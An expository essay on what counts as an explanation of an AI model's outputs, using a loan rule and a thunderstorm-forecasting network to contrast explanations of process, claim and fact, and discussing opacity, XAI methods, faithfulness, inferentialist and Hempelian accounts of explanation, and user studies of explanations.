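# What Counts as an Explanation of an AI Model's Outputs

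## What is to be explained: the process, the claim or the fact

An explanation of an AI model's output answers a question about why the model returned that output, or about why the output is true or worth believing. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input (for example, a photograph or a set of weather measurements) into an output, such as a class, a number, a forecast, a sentence or a proof. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, so programmers do not write the function by hand. The resulting function can be accurate even if no one, including its makers, can follow how it gets from input to output. The field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to reduce this difficulty.

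Philosophers of science have argued about explanation since the 1940s without agreeing on a theory of it. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) uses a working definition, in which an explanation answers a question of the form "Why is it the case that...?" The thing being asked about is called the explanandum. A good deal of confusion about explaining AI models starts with the explanandum, because people can ask about several different things when they ask about a single output.

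### A loan rule

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by doubling their yearly income and subtracting three times their debt, both in thousands. It approves anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 25 scores 100 − 75 = 25, and the bank refuses the loan.

When the applicant asks why, one answer is the sum just given. It fully explains the process, that is, why the rule returned a refusal for these inputs. As Räz points out, when a formula is this simple and has only a few variables, stating it fully explains its output.

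The sum may well not satisfy the applicant. The bank treats a low score as a sign that a borrower will probably not repay, but the sum gives no reason to believe that. It also doesn't explain why the bank multiplies debt by three. If the bank had multiplied it by two, the same applicant would have scored 50 and got the loan. The question is now why anyone should accept the bank's claim about this borrower. To defend that claim, the bank needs other evidence, most likely the repayment records of earlier borrowers with similar scores.

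Suppose the records are excellent, and nearly everyone with a score of 25 has defaulted. That still doesn't explain why this applicant would default, if they would. Perhaps their job is insecure, or the interest on the old debt uses up their wages. This is a question about the fact, and the answer lies in the applicant's circumstances, about which the rule uses only two numbers.

The distinction between claim and fact is older than machine learning. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel separated why-questions that seek an explanation from epistemic ones, which seek grounds for belief. Someone who hears that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic, and asks why that should be so, usually wants evidence. Someone seeking an explanation normally already accepts the fact. Hempel added that an adequate explanation of a fact also supplies potential grounds for believing it. But grounds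 for believing a fact need not explain it. The repayment records may be overwhelming evidence of a coming default and contain nothing about its cause. Someone who asks about the process also wants an explanation, but of an event in a computer.

Even the question about the process can be read narrowly or broadly. Räz lists several things a person in the applicant's position might want to know: which figures the bank fed in, why the result was a refusal rather than an approval, what small change would have reversed it, or which formula the bank used and why it did not use another. The choice among these matters because advice on how to get over the threshold treats the formula as fixed, and the formula may be what the applicant wants to dispute.

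### A thunderstorm forecast

Anyone who can multiply can answer the question about the process for the loan rule, but not for a neural network, a model built from many layers of simple interconnected units. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart discusses scientists who learn from such a network that a thunderstorm will occur, and asks whether this means they understand why it occurs. He also cautions that many weather networks return long lists of numbers in which a storm appears as a pattern, and a person has to recognise the pattern before there is any statement about a storm to explain.

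Some networks give outputs that are closer to the statement itself. *Inferring Thunderstorm Occurrence from Vertical Profiles of Convection-Permitting Simulations* (Vahid Yousefnia, Metzl and Bölle, 2024) presents a network that takes a conventional computer forecast of ten quantities, including temperature, humidity, wind and cloud ice, at 65 heights above a point in Central Europe. It returns the probability of a thunderstorm at that point, defined as a lightning flash less than 15 km away and less than 30 minutes before or after the time being forecast. Suppose it returns 0.80 for a certain town at five in the afternoon.

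Why 0.80? Part of the answer is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Another part is a correction that has nothing to do with the afternoon in question. The researchers trained the network on 400,000 examples, half of them thunderstorms, because storms are too rare for the network to learn from otherwise: in July and August they occur at only about 2 per cent of places and hours in the region. So they convert the network's raw figure *p*′ into a probability *p* using the true frequency *g*:

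*p* = *g p*′ / (*g p*′ + (1 − *g*)(1 − *p*′))

With *g* at 0.0193, a raw figure of 0.9 becomes a probability of about 0.15, and reaching 0.80 takes a raw figure of about 0.995. Anyone explaining the number has to mention this step, though no one explaining the storm would.

The grounds for accepting the forecast are different again. Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues tested the network on 100,000 cases from the summer of 2023, a season they had kept out of training. On forecasts up to at least 11 hours ahead, it did better than an earlier network that used 21 standard storm indicators. A forecaster can rely on that record without knowing any of the network's internal numbers.

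Meteorology explains the storm, if it comes, by moist air near the ground, a layering of the atmosphere in which rising air keeps rising, and something to set it off. The researchers looked for a link between the network and the weather using saliency maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each input. They found that the network relied on ice particles near the top of the weather-bearing layer, cloud cover, instability and low-level moisture, all of which fit established theory. To the network these are all simply useful inputs, but they do not all relate to the storm in the same way. Ice that high up is largely a sign that a storm cloud has already grown tall, though it also helps produce lightning, whereas low-level moisture is among the conditions that let the cloud grow.

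### Explanation, justification and understanding

To justify a claim is to give grounds for accepting it, which can be done without explaining how the model works. Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* discusses an argument by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek that extensive testing and robustness checks may be enough to make a model's outputs credible. Such grounds do not always satisfy people. Boge recounts that a conference audience was asked to choose between a human surgeon, with a 15 per cent risk of death, and a robot whose workings nobody knows, with a 2 per cent risk. All but one chose the human. The question stipulates both risks, so the audience wanted something other than evidence about which surgeon is safer.

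A person can receive an explanation without gaining understanding. Beisbart draws together several philosophical accounts of explanatory understanding, which means understanding why something is so. On his summary, a person needs an explanation that is correct at least in central respects (how much falsehood it may contain is disputed), must accept it with some justification, and must be able to reason with it. An applicant who can recite the bank's formula but cannot work out how paying off part of the debt would affect the decision does not understand the decision, despite having the explanation. The feeling of having understood is poor evidence either way, since people have had it about explanations that explain very little.

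Objectual understanding is a looser kind of understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a subject connect. A forecaster who knows that moisture, instability and lightning tend to occur together has some of it, even if she cannot explain why yesterday's storm broke where it did.

### Opacity

Writers on AI often call models black boxes, or opaque. The standard definition of opacity, which Boge quotes, comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Opacity is therefore relative to a person. The loan rule is transparent to the bank but opaque to an applicant who has never seen it, and the bank could change that by telling the applicant the rule in one sentence.

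Disclosing a neural network's training process is not enough to make it understood. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, where we do not know what real-world patterns the finished function encodes, from learning opacity, where we do not understand how training led to that function. Even designers, who have full access to the training process, may not understand it, partly because a small change in the starting values can grow into a large difference later.

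What counts as an "epistemically relevant" element is harder to define. If only justification matters, a model with a good test record might have few relevant elements still hidden. Boge thinks this is too narrow, because people also want to understand models and their outputs. He observes that talk of black boxes may refer to details of the model itself or to details about its outcomes. An engineer might trace every step by which the network arrived at 0.80 without knowing why the air over that town is about to produce lightning. A meteorologist might know why lightning is likely but not how the network arrived at its number.

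### What the methods return

The simplest way to avoid an opaque model is to train one that is simple enough to read. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* calls this interpretability by design and contrasts it with post-hoc interpretability, where people apply a separate method to a model after training. The loan rule is readable by design. For other models, there are four common kinds of method, and they return quite different things.

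Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The number usually depends on a comparison. For example, our applicant scores 35 points lower than a typical applicant, who has an income of 60, a debt of 20 and a score of 60. An attribution would assign 20 of those points to income and 15 to debt. Saliency maps are a related method for networks.

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original. *Local Model-Agnostic Methods*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes a widely used surrogate method called LIME, which replaces the complex model with a readable one that holds near a single case. For the storm network, the surrogate might be a short formula relating humidity and instability to the probability. It would work for afternoons much like this one but might be useless for others.

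A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have produced a different result. For example, a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant's debt had been 20 or their income had been 57.5. The applicant cannot learn from this whether the threshold is sensible.

Circuit analysis produces a partial map of a network's internal components, showing what each responds to and how one influences the next on the way to the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a method of this type to study the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Such work also explains a model after it has been trained, though some researchers distinguish it from post-hoc explanation.

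### Faithfulness and reliability

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) distinguishes two standards that are easily confused. Reliability is whether the model's predictions match what happens in the world, and faithfulness is whether the explanation matches the model. If a clerk wrongly tells the applicant that she was refused because of her postcode, the explanation is unfaithful, however well the rule predicts defaults. Showing her the formula would be a faithful explanation even if the rule predicted nothing.

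A model's reliability can be checked against outcomes without looking inside the model. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (Pathak, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compares StormScope, a network that learned from satellite, radar and lightning data without a conventional weather model, with a leading American forecasting system on 929 forecasts. StormScope correctly predicted 75 per cent of radar echoes from moderate to heavy rain half an hour ahead and 50 per cent two hours ahead, compared with 47 and 34 per cent for the conventional system. StormScope also raised fewer false alarms. Meteorologists also use "reliable" in a narrower sense, for forecasts whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies. By that measure, StormScope did better than the conventional system but still overestimated the chance of storms.

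Faithfulness is harder to check. A fluent and persuasive explanation, usually called *plausible*, can still miss the computations that led to the output. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers have to rely on indirect measures, whose results can vary across tasks and models. One such measure, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. It compares the accuracy of observers' predictions with and without the explanation.

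This test is sensible, but passing it shows less than one might want. Suppose the clerk says that the bank takes income, subtracts one and a half times the debt, and requires at least 20. If the bank's computer uses a different formula that always gives the same decision, the applicant could predict every decision correctly from the clerk's account, even though it doesn't describe the computer's calculation. That hardly matters for a loan, but it matters a good deal when the question is how a network arrives at its forecasts, since very different internal processes can lead to the same outputs.

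### Three answers

One view is that an explanation of an output must give its inferential relations: what supports it, what it commits us to and what would count against it. In the case of the forecast, moist and unstable air supports it, it commits us to expecting lightning within 15 km, and a quiet afternoon would be evidence that something was wrong. This view draws on inferentialism, which holds that a claim has its meaning through such relations. An explanation of this kind mainly answers the question about the claim, but it can also help answer the question about the fact when the supporting considerations are also causes.

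Another answer is the process that produced the output. On this view, an explanation has to show how the model got from this input to this output. The main standard is faithfulness, so an explanation fails if it describes a route the model did not take, even if that route is sound. The explanation should include the correction for rare storms and any programming error that contributed to the output.

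The remaining answer is that an explanation should give the model's reasons, the considerations on which it based its judgement. Much of the demand for explainable AI seems to be a demand for reasons. Zerilli (2022) observes that most research in the field treats explanation as a way for interested parties to assess whether an automated decision is justified. Boge discusses a case, due to Kevin Baum and colleagues, in which a hiring system ranks a Black woman named April last. A human decision-maker can bear responsibility for excluding her if they have a suitable explanation of what drove the ranking. A person's reason can be both what led her to a judgement and what she would offer in its defence. A model's reasons would therefore answer the questions about process and claim together, provided that a model has reasons at all. Nobody would say that the loan formula has reasons, though the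 people who chose its multipliers presumably had some.

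## Explanation as showing what an output follows from and what follows from it

The score of 25 that the bank's computer returns is only a number until the bank takes it to mean that the applicant will probably not repay. It then becomes a judgement. People can doubt a judgement, support it with evidence, or point out that it conflicts with something else the bank believes, but they can't do any of this with a bare number. Philosophers who defend the inferential view think an explanation of the output has to treat it as a judgement, and therefore has to show how it connects with other judgements.

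### The space of reasons

The view goes back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. As McDowell explains in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, Sellars argued in 1956 that when we say someone knows something, we place her state in "the logical space of reasons", where people give grounds for their claims and defend them. This is more than describing the state. For example, a forecaster who knows that a storm is coming is entitled to say so, and a complete description of her brain would leave out that entitlement.

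McDowell points out that Sellars meant the idea to cover much more than knowledge. Sellars applied it to an object's looking red to someone, and even to thinking of a celestial city, neither of which is knowledge. Brandom (2026) likewise reads Sellars as saying that to call something a belief at all is to place it in a space "articulated by relations of what is a reason for what".

We explain a belief by showing that it was sensible given the person's other beliefs, whereas mechanics explains an event by showing that it is an instance of how things regularly happen. McDowell once wrote as if every explanation had to be one of these two types, but he has since withdrawn that view. The correction is useful for AI because an account of a network's arithmetic does not obviously belong to either type.

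Robert Brandom developed Sellars's idea into a theory of what people do when they assert something. According to Brandom (2018), a speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and other people can always ask whether she is entitled to it. Understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it. The storm forecast commits the speaker to nearby lightning, moist and unstable air would entitle her to it, and a clear sky is incompatible with it.

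Brandom gives the example of a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as any human observer, but Brandom denies that it has the concept of red, because it does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", following from "That's scarlet", or implying "That's colored". The parrot can respond differently to different things, but Brandom notes that any device capable of avoiding obstacles can do that too.

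Brandom's example may underestimate parrots. In *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, Nelson objects that Brandom treats them as little better than thermostats, and uses the talking parrot Alex to argue that some are more capable than that. But if Alex could tell what follows from there being four of something, he would pass Brandom's test. Brandom would then have chosen the wrong animal for his example, but the objection would not undermine his standard for having a concept.

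Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, divide the general theory into two claims: an expression's role in inference determines its meaning, and to understand the expression is to know that role. The rival approach starts from links between words and things, such as the link between "Vienna" and the city, and uses them to explain how we reason with the words. Inferentialists start from the reasoning and use it to explain the links. The easiest case for them is "and". Someone seems to know everything about what "and" means if they know that you can conclude A from "A and B", that you can also conclude B from it, and that you can conclude "A and B" from A and B taken together.

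A word such as "red" is harder, because no amount of moving from sentence to sentence would connect it with red things. Inferentialists who want to cover the whole of language therefore add rules for getting from perception into the network of claims and from the network out to action. The bank's judgement has both kinds of connection. It starts from figures on an application form and ends with the bank keeping its money. (Some philosophers treat scientific models similarly, as things that represent the world by letting us draw conclusions about it.)

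Inferentialists also disagree about whether the inferences that matter are those people actually draw or those they ought to draw. The second reading is more useful for explanation, because the applicant may already know that the bank draws an unfavorable conclusion from her debt and may object that it shouldn't.

### From meaning to explanation

According to the argument about AI, an output is at first only a response to an input, like the parrot's squawk, however reliable. It counts as a judgement for us only because we connect it with other things we accept. So someone who wants the judgement explained wants to know about those connections, and an account that omits them explains something else. Because the output only has to be a judgement for us, the argument does not require the computer to take on commitments of its own. Whether a language model can do that is a separate question.

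An explanation of this kind for the loan refusal would start with the reasons for the judgement, which are that the applicant's debt is half her income and that nearly everyone with a similar score has defaulted. It would then set out what follows from the judgement. The bank has to expect other people with a score of 25 to default too, and to be consistent it has to refuse an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 7, who scores 39. The explanation would also include what would count against the judgement, such as a record of the applicant repaying two larger loans on a smaller income. If the bank's credit card department had just offered her a high limit because she was a very safe customer, the bank would hold two incompatible positions and would have to give one up.

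This explanation gives the applicant a list of things she can dispute, and it makes almost no use of the sum 100 − 75 = 25. She can ask whether the earlier borrowers were really like her, or produce the record of the loans she repaid.

The argument's last step is weak. Even if nothing is a judgement unless it has a place among other judgements, an explanation of a judgement doesn't always have to show that place. A coin is money only because of banks and laws, but I can explain how it got under the sofa without mentioning either. Likewise, a technician can explain why the computer returned a refusal by going through the arithmetic. The argument needs the extra premise that the person asking wants to know whether the judgement is a good one, as loan applicants often do but technicians rarely do.

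### Necessary or sufficient

The inferential view can therefore mean either that showing inferential relations is necessary for explaining an output or that it is sufficient.

The technician's explanation is a problem for the claim that an explanation must show what an output follows from and what follows from it. A defender of that claim might reply that the technician's listener has to know what a refusal is, which means knowing what follows from one. That is right, but the listener already knows this, so the technician need not state it. Understanding any explanation of the output may require knowing the output's inferential relations, but the explanation itself has to state them only when someone asks why they should accept what the output claims.

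The claim of sufficiency faces a more serious objection. Berman's doctoral thesis, *What do you base that conclusion on?* (University of Gothenburg, 2026), gives the hypothetical example of Oliver, who applies for sickness benefit. The agency rejects his application and tells him in a letter that he could do other jobs despite his condition. The real reason is that the caseworker suspects he is faking his symptoms, because he lives in a neighbourhood with repeated reports of welfare fraud. The stated reason may be true, it may support the decision, and Oliver can challenge it. The letter therefore meets all the requirements of the inferential view, but it doesn't tell Oliver why the agency rejected his application.

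Berman uses the case to distinguish arguments from explanations. An argument is meant to convince someone of an unsettled claim, while an explanation of a judgement is meant to help someone understand what the judgement rests on. The two often coincide, so the difference is easy to miss when we trust the speaker. An inferentialist can respond with a narrower claim, that the agency's letter is enough to answer whether Oliver should get the benefit but not how the agency decided. This response seems right, but accepting it means giving up the hope that inferential relations are all there is to explaining an output.

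### Displaying a relation and being able to use it

A second gap lies between giving people an explanation and their understanding it. A bank could list every relevant relation in a forty-page letter, and the applicant may still not understand the decision. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez thinks the field should worry less about what counts as an explanation and more about whether people understand the system. He treats understanding as an ability.

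Páez takes the idea from the philosophers of science Henk de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski. De Regt gives the example of a student who correctly answers that increasing CO2 causes global warming, but who cannot use that knowledge because she has no model of the greenhouse effect. According to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, to understand warming she would have to be able to work out how things would have gone under other conditions, predict the effects of a given change, and find ways to get a result she wants. Páez adds that fixing a system, profiting from it and gaming it are all signs of understanding it.

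Researchers can test for abilities because they show in behaviour, and Páez reports discouraging results for some popular methods. In a 2021 experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave people different explanations of a system's advice, then tested whether they could identify the factor that had decided a case and whether they could predict the advice in new situations. People who saw only counterfactuals ("if this had been lower, the advice would have been different") did no better on either task than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw rules were better at identifying the decisive factor but no better at prediction. In another study, by Alqaraawi and colleagues, saliency maps helped people very little in predicting how a network would classify new images.

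A counterfactual states a true inferential relation, but its limitation seems to be that it states only one. Stefan Buijsman, whom Páez quotes, concludes that a counterfactual helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation. If the bank tells our applicant that she would have got the loan with a debt of 20, she learns about only one other case. She could start working out cases for herself if the bank told her that every thousand of debt cancels out fifteen hundred of income.

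It is clearer to distinguish an explanation from the ability it gives its audience. The explanation states what an output follows from and what follows from it, and the audience's ability to reason with these relations is the test of whether the explanation has worked. If a good explanation were simply whatever gives its audience this ability, the same letter would be a good explanation for an accountant and a bad one for a teenager. Páez accepts this, since he thinks standards of understanding vary with context. A more serious difficulty is that people can acquire the ability without any explanation. A clerk who has watched ten thousand decisions may predict the next one perfectly and have no idea what it was based on.

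### Explanations as arguments

The thought that explaining is a kind of inferring is much older than machine learning. Hempel's deductive-nomological model, which he first published with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, treats an explanation as an argument of this form:

L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ (general laws)
C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ (particular circumstances)
therefore E (the explanandum)

E must follow deductively from the other statements, the laws must be general, and every statement in the argument must be true. Berman's example is a toddler who falls over while learning to walk. The circumstance is that the child's centre of mass has moved outside its base of support, and the law is that unsupported bodies accelerate towards the ground. Hempel also allowed statistical laws, of the form "a proportion *r* of things of one kind are also of another kind". With such a law, the premises do not entail E, but they make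 it highly probable if *r* is close to 1.

In 2021 Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher proposed applying this model of explanation to neural networks. The network's weights (its internal numbers) and architecture take the place of the laws, the input supplies the circumstances, and the classification follows from these by calculation. They conclude that complexity does not make a network any less explainable, because even an enormous calculation is still a deduction.

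Páez replies that the weights of a trained network are nothing like laws. Hempel insisted that a law cannot be a summary of particular facts, and Páez thinks a list of weights is just such a summary. This is hard to accept, since a few pages earlier in the same chapter he compares a trained model to a law of nature because the model covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. The loan rule also applies to every possible applicant. If the loan rule isn't a law, the better reason is that it holds only because the bank adopted it and could replace it.

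For the inferential view, it matters more which conclusion the argument reaches. From the bank's rule and the applicant's figures we can deduce that the computer will return a refusal, but to infer whether she will repay we need a generalisation about borrowers. If 95 per cent of people with her score have defaulted, Hempel's statistical model gives us an argument that she will very probably default. Páez objects that such a generalisation only repeats that the bank's model is reliable and adds nothing about how it reached a particular prediction. He is right, but the model's reliability does support the bank's claim. Hempel's schema fits both the question about the process and the question about the claim, so we can't tell from the schema alone which of them someone has answered.

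Philip Kitcher's theory is closer in spirit to the inferential view, because on his account no argument explains anything in isolation. He held that explaining means giving a unified account of many different phenomena. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), he compares collections of arguments that derive some of the statements we accept from others. The best collection derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument, where a pattern is a reusable template. The patterns must also be strict, since a template that anything could fill would unify everything trivially. An argument explains its conclusion if it belongs to the best collection.

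Suppose one bank defends each loan refusal with a new rule, such as that one applicant is a tenant or that another changed jobs in March, while a second bank always argues that the repayments would take up too much of what the applicant has left after her existing debts. The second bank's pattern of argument also accounts for missed rent and unpaid bills. Kitcher's theory gives us a reason to prefer its explanations even if both banks turn down the same people. Under this theory, we also assess each explanation in light of the whole body of judgement, which the inferential view requires and a list of supporting facts leaves out.

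### The flagpole and its shadow

The standard objection to treating explanations as inferences involves a flagpole. Suppose the pole is 10 metres high and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. We can deduce from these facts and the geometry of light that the shadow is 10 metres long. We can equally well deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's position. Both arguments are valid and use the same law and true premises, but only the first is an explanation, because the shadow's length does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high.

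AI models' outputs often raise the same problem, because a model will use anything that helps it predict. The storm network from the previous section relied on ice high in the atmosphere, which is largely a sign that a storm cloud has already grown. Similarly, a bank's model might use the fact that people who have recently pawned a watch tend to default. Pawning a watch is a good reason to expect a default, but it would be odd to say that it is why the person defaults.

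Kitcher's answer was to count patterns of derivation. We can derive a flagpole's height from how it was made, and the same pattern gives us the sizes of objects in the dark, which cast no shadow. Adding derivations from shadows would give us one more pattern and no new conclusions, so the best collection leaves them out. A critic can reply that every object has a shadow it would cast in a given light, so the extra pattern covers objects in the dark as well. Even if Kitcher can answer that, his account makes the direction of explanation depend on how many patterns we need, when it seems to depend more on the poles and shadows themselves.

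Another answer draws on the what-if inferences that Kuorikoski and Ylikoski emphasise. If someone saws two metres off the pole, we can conclude that the shadow will be two metres shorter, but if someone shortens the shadow by shining a lamp on it, we can't conclude anything about the pole. The two arguments looked alike only because we considered the pole and the shadow as they are. When we also consider what follows from changing them, we can infer from the pole to the shadow but not the reverse. Inferentialists have a precedent for including such cases, since Murzi and Steinberger mention that Sellars himself gave a special role to inferences that hold under counterfactual suppositions.

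Defenders of causal theories of explanation will say that this concedes their point. Sawing the pole shortens the shadow because heights cause shadows, so the explanation depended on causation all along. Inferentialists reply that to grasp a causal claim is to be able to draw just these inferences, and that nobody has said what else there is to grasp. Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord go further in *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry*, where they develop an inferential theory of explanation and argue that it accounts for why explanation runs in only one direction better than causal theories do. The two sides disagree about whether causal relations make the inferences good or whether our talk of causes is a way of endorsing the inferences.

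We can explain a loan refusal without choosing between the two theories. On both, an explanation of why the applicant will default must distinguish what would change whether she repays from what is only a sign that she will not. A plain list of supporting considerations does not make this distinction. But the flagpole example is not an objection when the question is whether to believe the claim. Measuring the shadow is a good way to find a flagpole's height, and it should convince someone who doubts the stated height.

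### Where an explanation can stop

The other main objection is that an inferential explanation would never end. Whether the applicant will repay depends on her wages, which depend on her employer, whose prospects depend on interest rates, and so on. Murzi and Steinberger describe the extreme version, semantic holism, which holds that a statement gets its meaning from its connections with every other statement in the language. If holism is true and an explanation must show all of an output's connections, then nobody has ever explained an output.

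Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, holism's best-known critics, warn in their book *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* that if the content of each belief depends on all the others, then people who disagree about anything at all may have no beliefs in common. The applicant and the bank would then not be arguing about the same claim. *Brandom's Burdens* (Fodor and Lepore 2001) raises a related problem for Brandom's theory, concerning compositionality, the way the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. In a reply to objections of this general kind, Brandom doubts that anyone can settle which type of theory of meaning is right before the theories are worked out in detail.

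Murzi and Steinberger think holism is much more believable as an account of what gives words their meaning than of what a speaker must know. They observe that it would be strange if understanding "measurable cardinal", a term from set theory, required seeing that if Puck is a cat then Puck is an animal. They credit Michael Dummett with an intermediate position, that words get their meanings in clusters. "Mother", "father" and "child" form one cluster, and "loan", "debt", "repay" and "default" might form another. On this position, the bank can stop explaining once it has related its judgement to the others in the cluster, though it is hard to say in general where a cluster ends.

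A simpler answer for explanation, which works even if holism is true, is that an explanation can stop when its audience can supply the rest. The person who asks already has most of the network. She knows what wages are and that people need them to repay debts, so the bank only has to supply what she is missing. People constantly give arguments with unstated premises, which are called enthymemes. Berman borrows an example in which someone suggests walking along Walnut Street and adds that it is shorter. The speaker doesn't need to say that shorter routes are better, because the listener can fill that in.

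An explanation that leaves out the rule behind a decision can lead its audience to assume the wrong one. Berman imagines a bank that adds up the digits of an applicant's annual income in euros and grants the loan if the total is even. Someone who earns €31,000 gets the loan, because 3 + 1 = 4. The bank tells every applicant that it decided "on the basis of your income", which is always true. A rejected applicant with a low income will naturally conclude that she earns too little, and a successful applicant with a high income will conclude that she earns enough. Both are mistaken, since the bank would turn down the applicant who earns €31,000 if she got a raise to €32,000.

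### Arguments drawn from a linear model

Berman's thesis is an attempt to give people short explanations without misleading them in this way. It starts with how doctors explain their judgements. Berman collected 12 dialogues, 130 utterances in all, from Norwegian consultations, a Swedish medical textbook and the conversations of American anaesthesiologists during operations. The speakers often supported a judgement with a premise but left out the general principle connecting the two. The sample is small, and Berman found the Norwegian dialogues by searching for the word "why", so we can conclude that doctors explain things like this but not how often.

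The next step was to get a computer to do the same for generalised linear models. These are models that multiply each input by a fixed number, add up the results and convert the total into a prediction:

E[*Y* | *X*] = *g*⁻¹(β₀ + Σ βᵢ*X*ᵢ)

Here the *X*ᵢ are the inputs, the βᵢ are their multipliers and β₀ is a constant. The function *g*⁻¹ turns the total into a prediction, such as a probability, and in the models Berman considers a higher total never gives a lower prediction. To explain why the prediction for one person differs from that for a reference person with inputs *R*ᵢ, the method uses each input's contribution, βᵢ(*X*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ). The explanation can then include a fact about the person, which Berman calls a datum, or a general pattern in the model, which he calls a warrant, and leave the other unstated.

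Our loan score has this form. The typical applicant has a debt of 20 and ours has 25, so debt contributes −3 × (25 − 20) = −15. The bank can explain the refusal by saying only that the applicant's debt is relatively high. She will take this to mean that the bank counts higher debts against people, and she will be right, because a debt above the reference value can make a negative contribution only if the multiplier is negative. The multiplier is the same for everybody, so her conclusion also holds for other applicants. Conversely, if the bank supports the refusal by saying only that it counts higher debts against people, she can correctly conclude that her own debt is above average.

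Nothing like this holds for a neural network. A feature attribution might correctly show that the applicant's high debt lowered her score, even though the same network raises the score for high debt in people with large incomes. She would naturally conclude that high debt lowers scores in general, which is false. Berman calls the result an illusion of explanatory grounding, in which both sides wrongly think they have established what the judgement is based on.

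Berman tried the method on a tool that Swedish clinics use to help doctors and patients decide about spinal surgery. Twelve linear models, one for each combination of four diagnoses and three outcomes, predict how satisfied the patient will be, how much pain will remain and how long the hospital stay will last. The new version lists facts such as "relatively mild back pain" next to the prediction. Users can open a panel to see the patterns behind them, for instance that for patients with spinal stenosis, less back pain raises the calculated probability of success by up to 13 percentage points.

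Four orthopaedic surgeons tried a prototype, three at a workshop and one alone. One of the three at the workshop was a collaborator on the research. Berman asked the surgeons to imagine a patient who wants to know where the computer's figure comes from. One surgeon shared his answer, which agreed with the model. He wrote that the patient's probability of being satisfied was 76 per cent, worse than the average patient's, because the patient had had back pain for a long time, had other illnesses and was of an age that lowered the chances somewhat. Two others were unsure how to tell a patient that the prediction came from historical data. One of them wondered whether to say that it came from a group of similar patients, which is not how a linear model works.

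The most interesting response came from a surgeon who asked whether the relationship between age and satisfaction was really a straight line. When Berman fitted a curve to the data, it bent slightly, peaking at around 35 years. The surgeon had learned what the model implied about age and seen that it didn't match what he knew about patients. According to the inferential view, a good explanation should make this possible. The study had four participants, one of them from the research team, so this is only an illustration. But neither the bare prediction nor a list of influential factors would have given the surgeon anything to disagree with.

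The guarantee covers conclusions about the model, not conclusions about patients. If severe back pain and long-lasting back pain usually occur together, and both make satisfaction less likely, training may still give one of them, say duration, a multiplier with the wrong sign. "The model associates a long duration of back pain with satisfaction" would then be true, but "patients with long-lasting back pain are more likely to be satisfied" would be false. Berman therefore recommends the wording that mentions the model. But a patient deciding whether to have an operation wants to know about patients, and these models are only moderately good at predicting. Given one patient who turned out satisfied and one who did not, they assign the higher probability to the satisfied one 65 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A patient can therefore fully understand the basis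 of a forecast and still have fairly weak grounds for accepting it.

### What readers want from an explanation

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain to online shoppers why a system had labelled a product review as fake. They began with the audience, interviewing ten people, all with university degrees, about how they spot fake reviews themselves. The interviewees trusted short reviews in plain words that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted contradictions, excessive detail and repeated urging to buy.

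The researchers built these cues into instructions for ChatGPT 5.0, which classified each review and wrote an explanation in everyday language. One explanation mentioned that the reviewer had bought the product as both a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. For comparison, the researchers used an existing classifier that highlights the words that most influenced its decision. After they removed 26 people who failed attention checks, 166 participants remained. Each participant compared the two kinds of explanation for six reviews on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

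| Quality | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with deciding | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

The written explanations did much better on every measure. But the first five rows should probably count as one result, because those ratings were almost perfectly correlated (about 0.99 for satisfaction and understandability). This suggests that people were reporting a general preference.

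In their comments, some participants treated the explanation as being about the review, others treated it as being about the system, and many mixed the two. One praised a written explanation for covering the wording, the contradictions and what one would expect of a real review compared with a fake one. The same person wanted a short note beside the highlighted words saying why they were relevant. Naveed and colleagues conclude that people hold explanations to a double accountability, expecting them to make the system's procedure intelligible and to connect the decision with evidence about the review that people can assess for themselves. Highlighted words address the procedure, but a reader who sees "great" and "daughter" in colour can't tell what they are evidence for. In the terms of the inferential view, the highlighting doesn't show what follows from what.

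This gives some support to the claim that people need inferential relations, and rather less to the claim that the relations are enough. The written explanations cited cues that people already believed in, so it is not surprising that people liked them. Those cues can be wrong, which means an explanation can fit well with a person's judgements even when some of them are mistaken. One interviewee had always thought that fake reviews were long and polished, and learned from the examples that they need not be.

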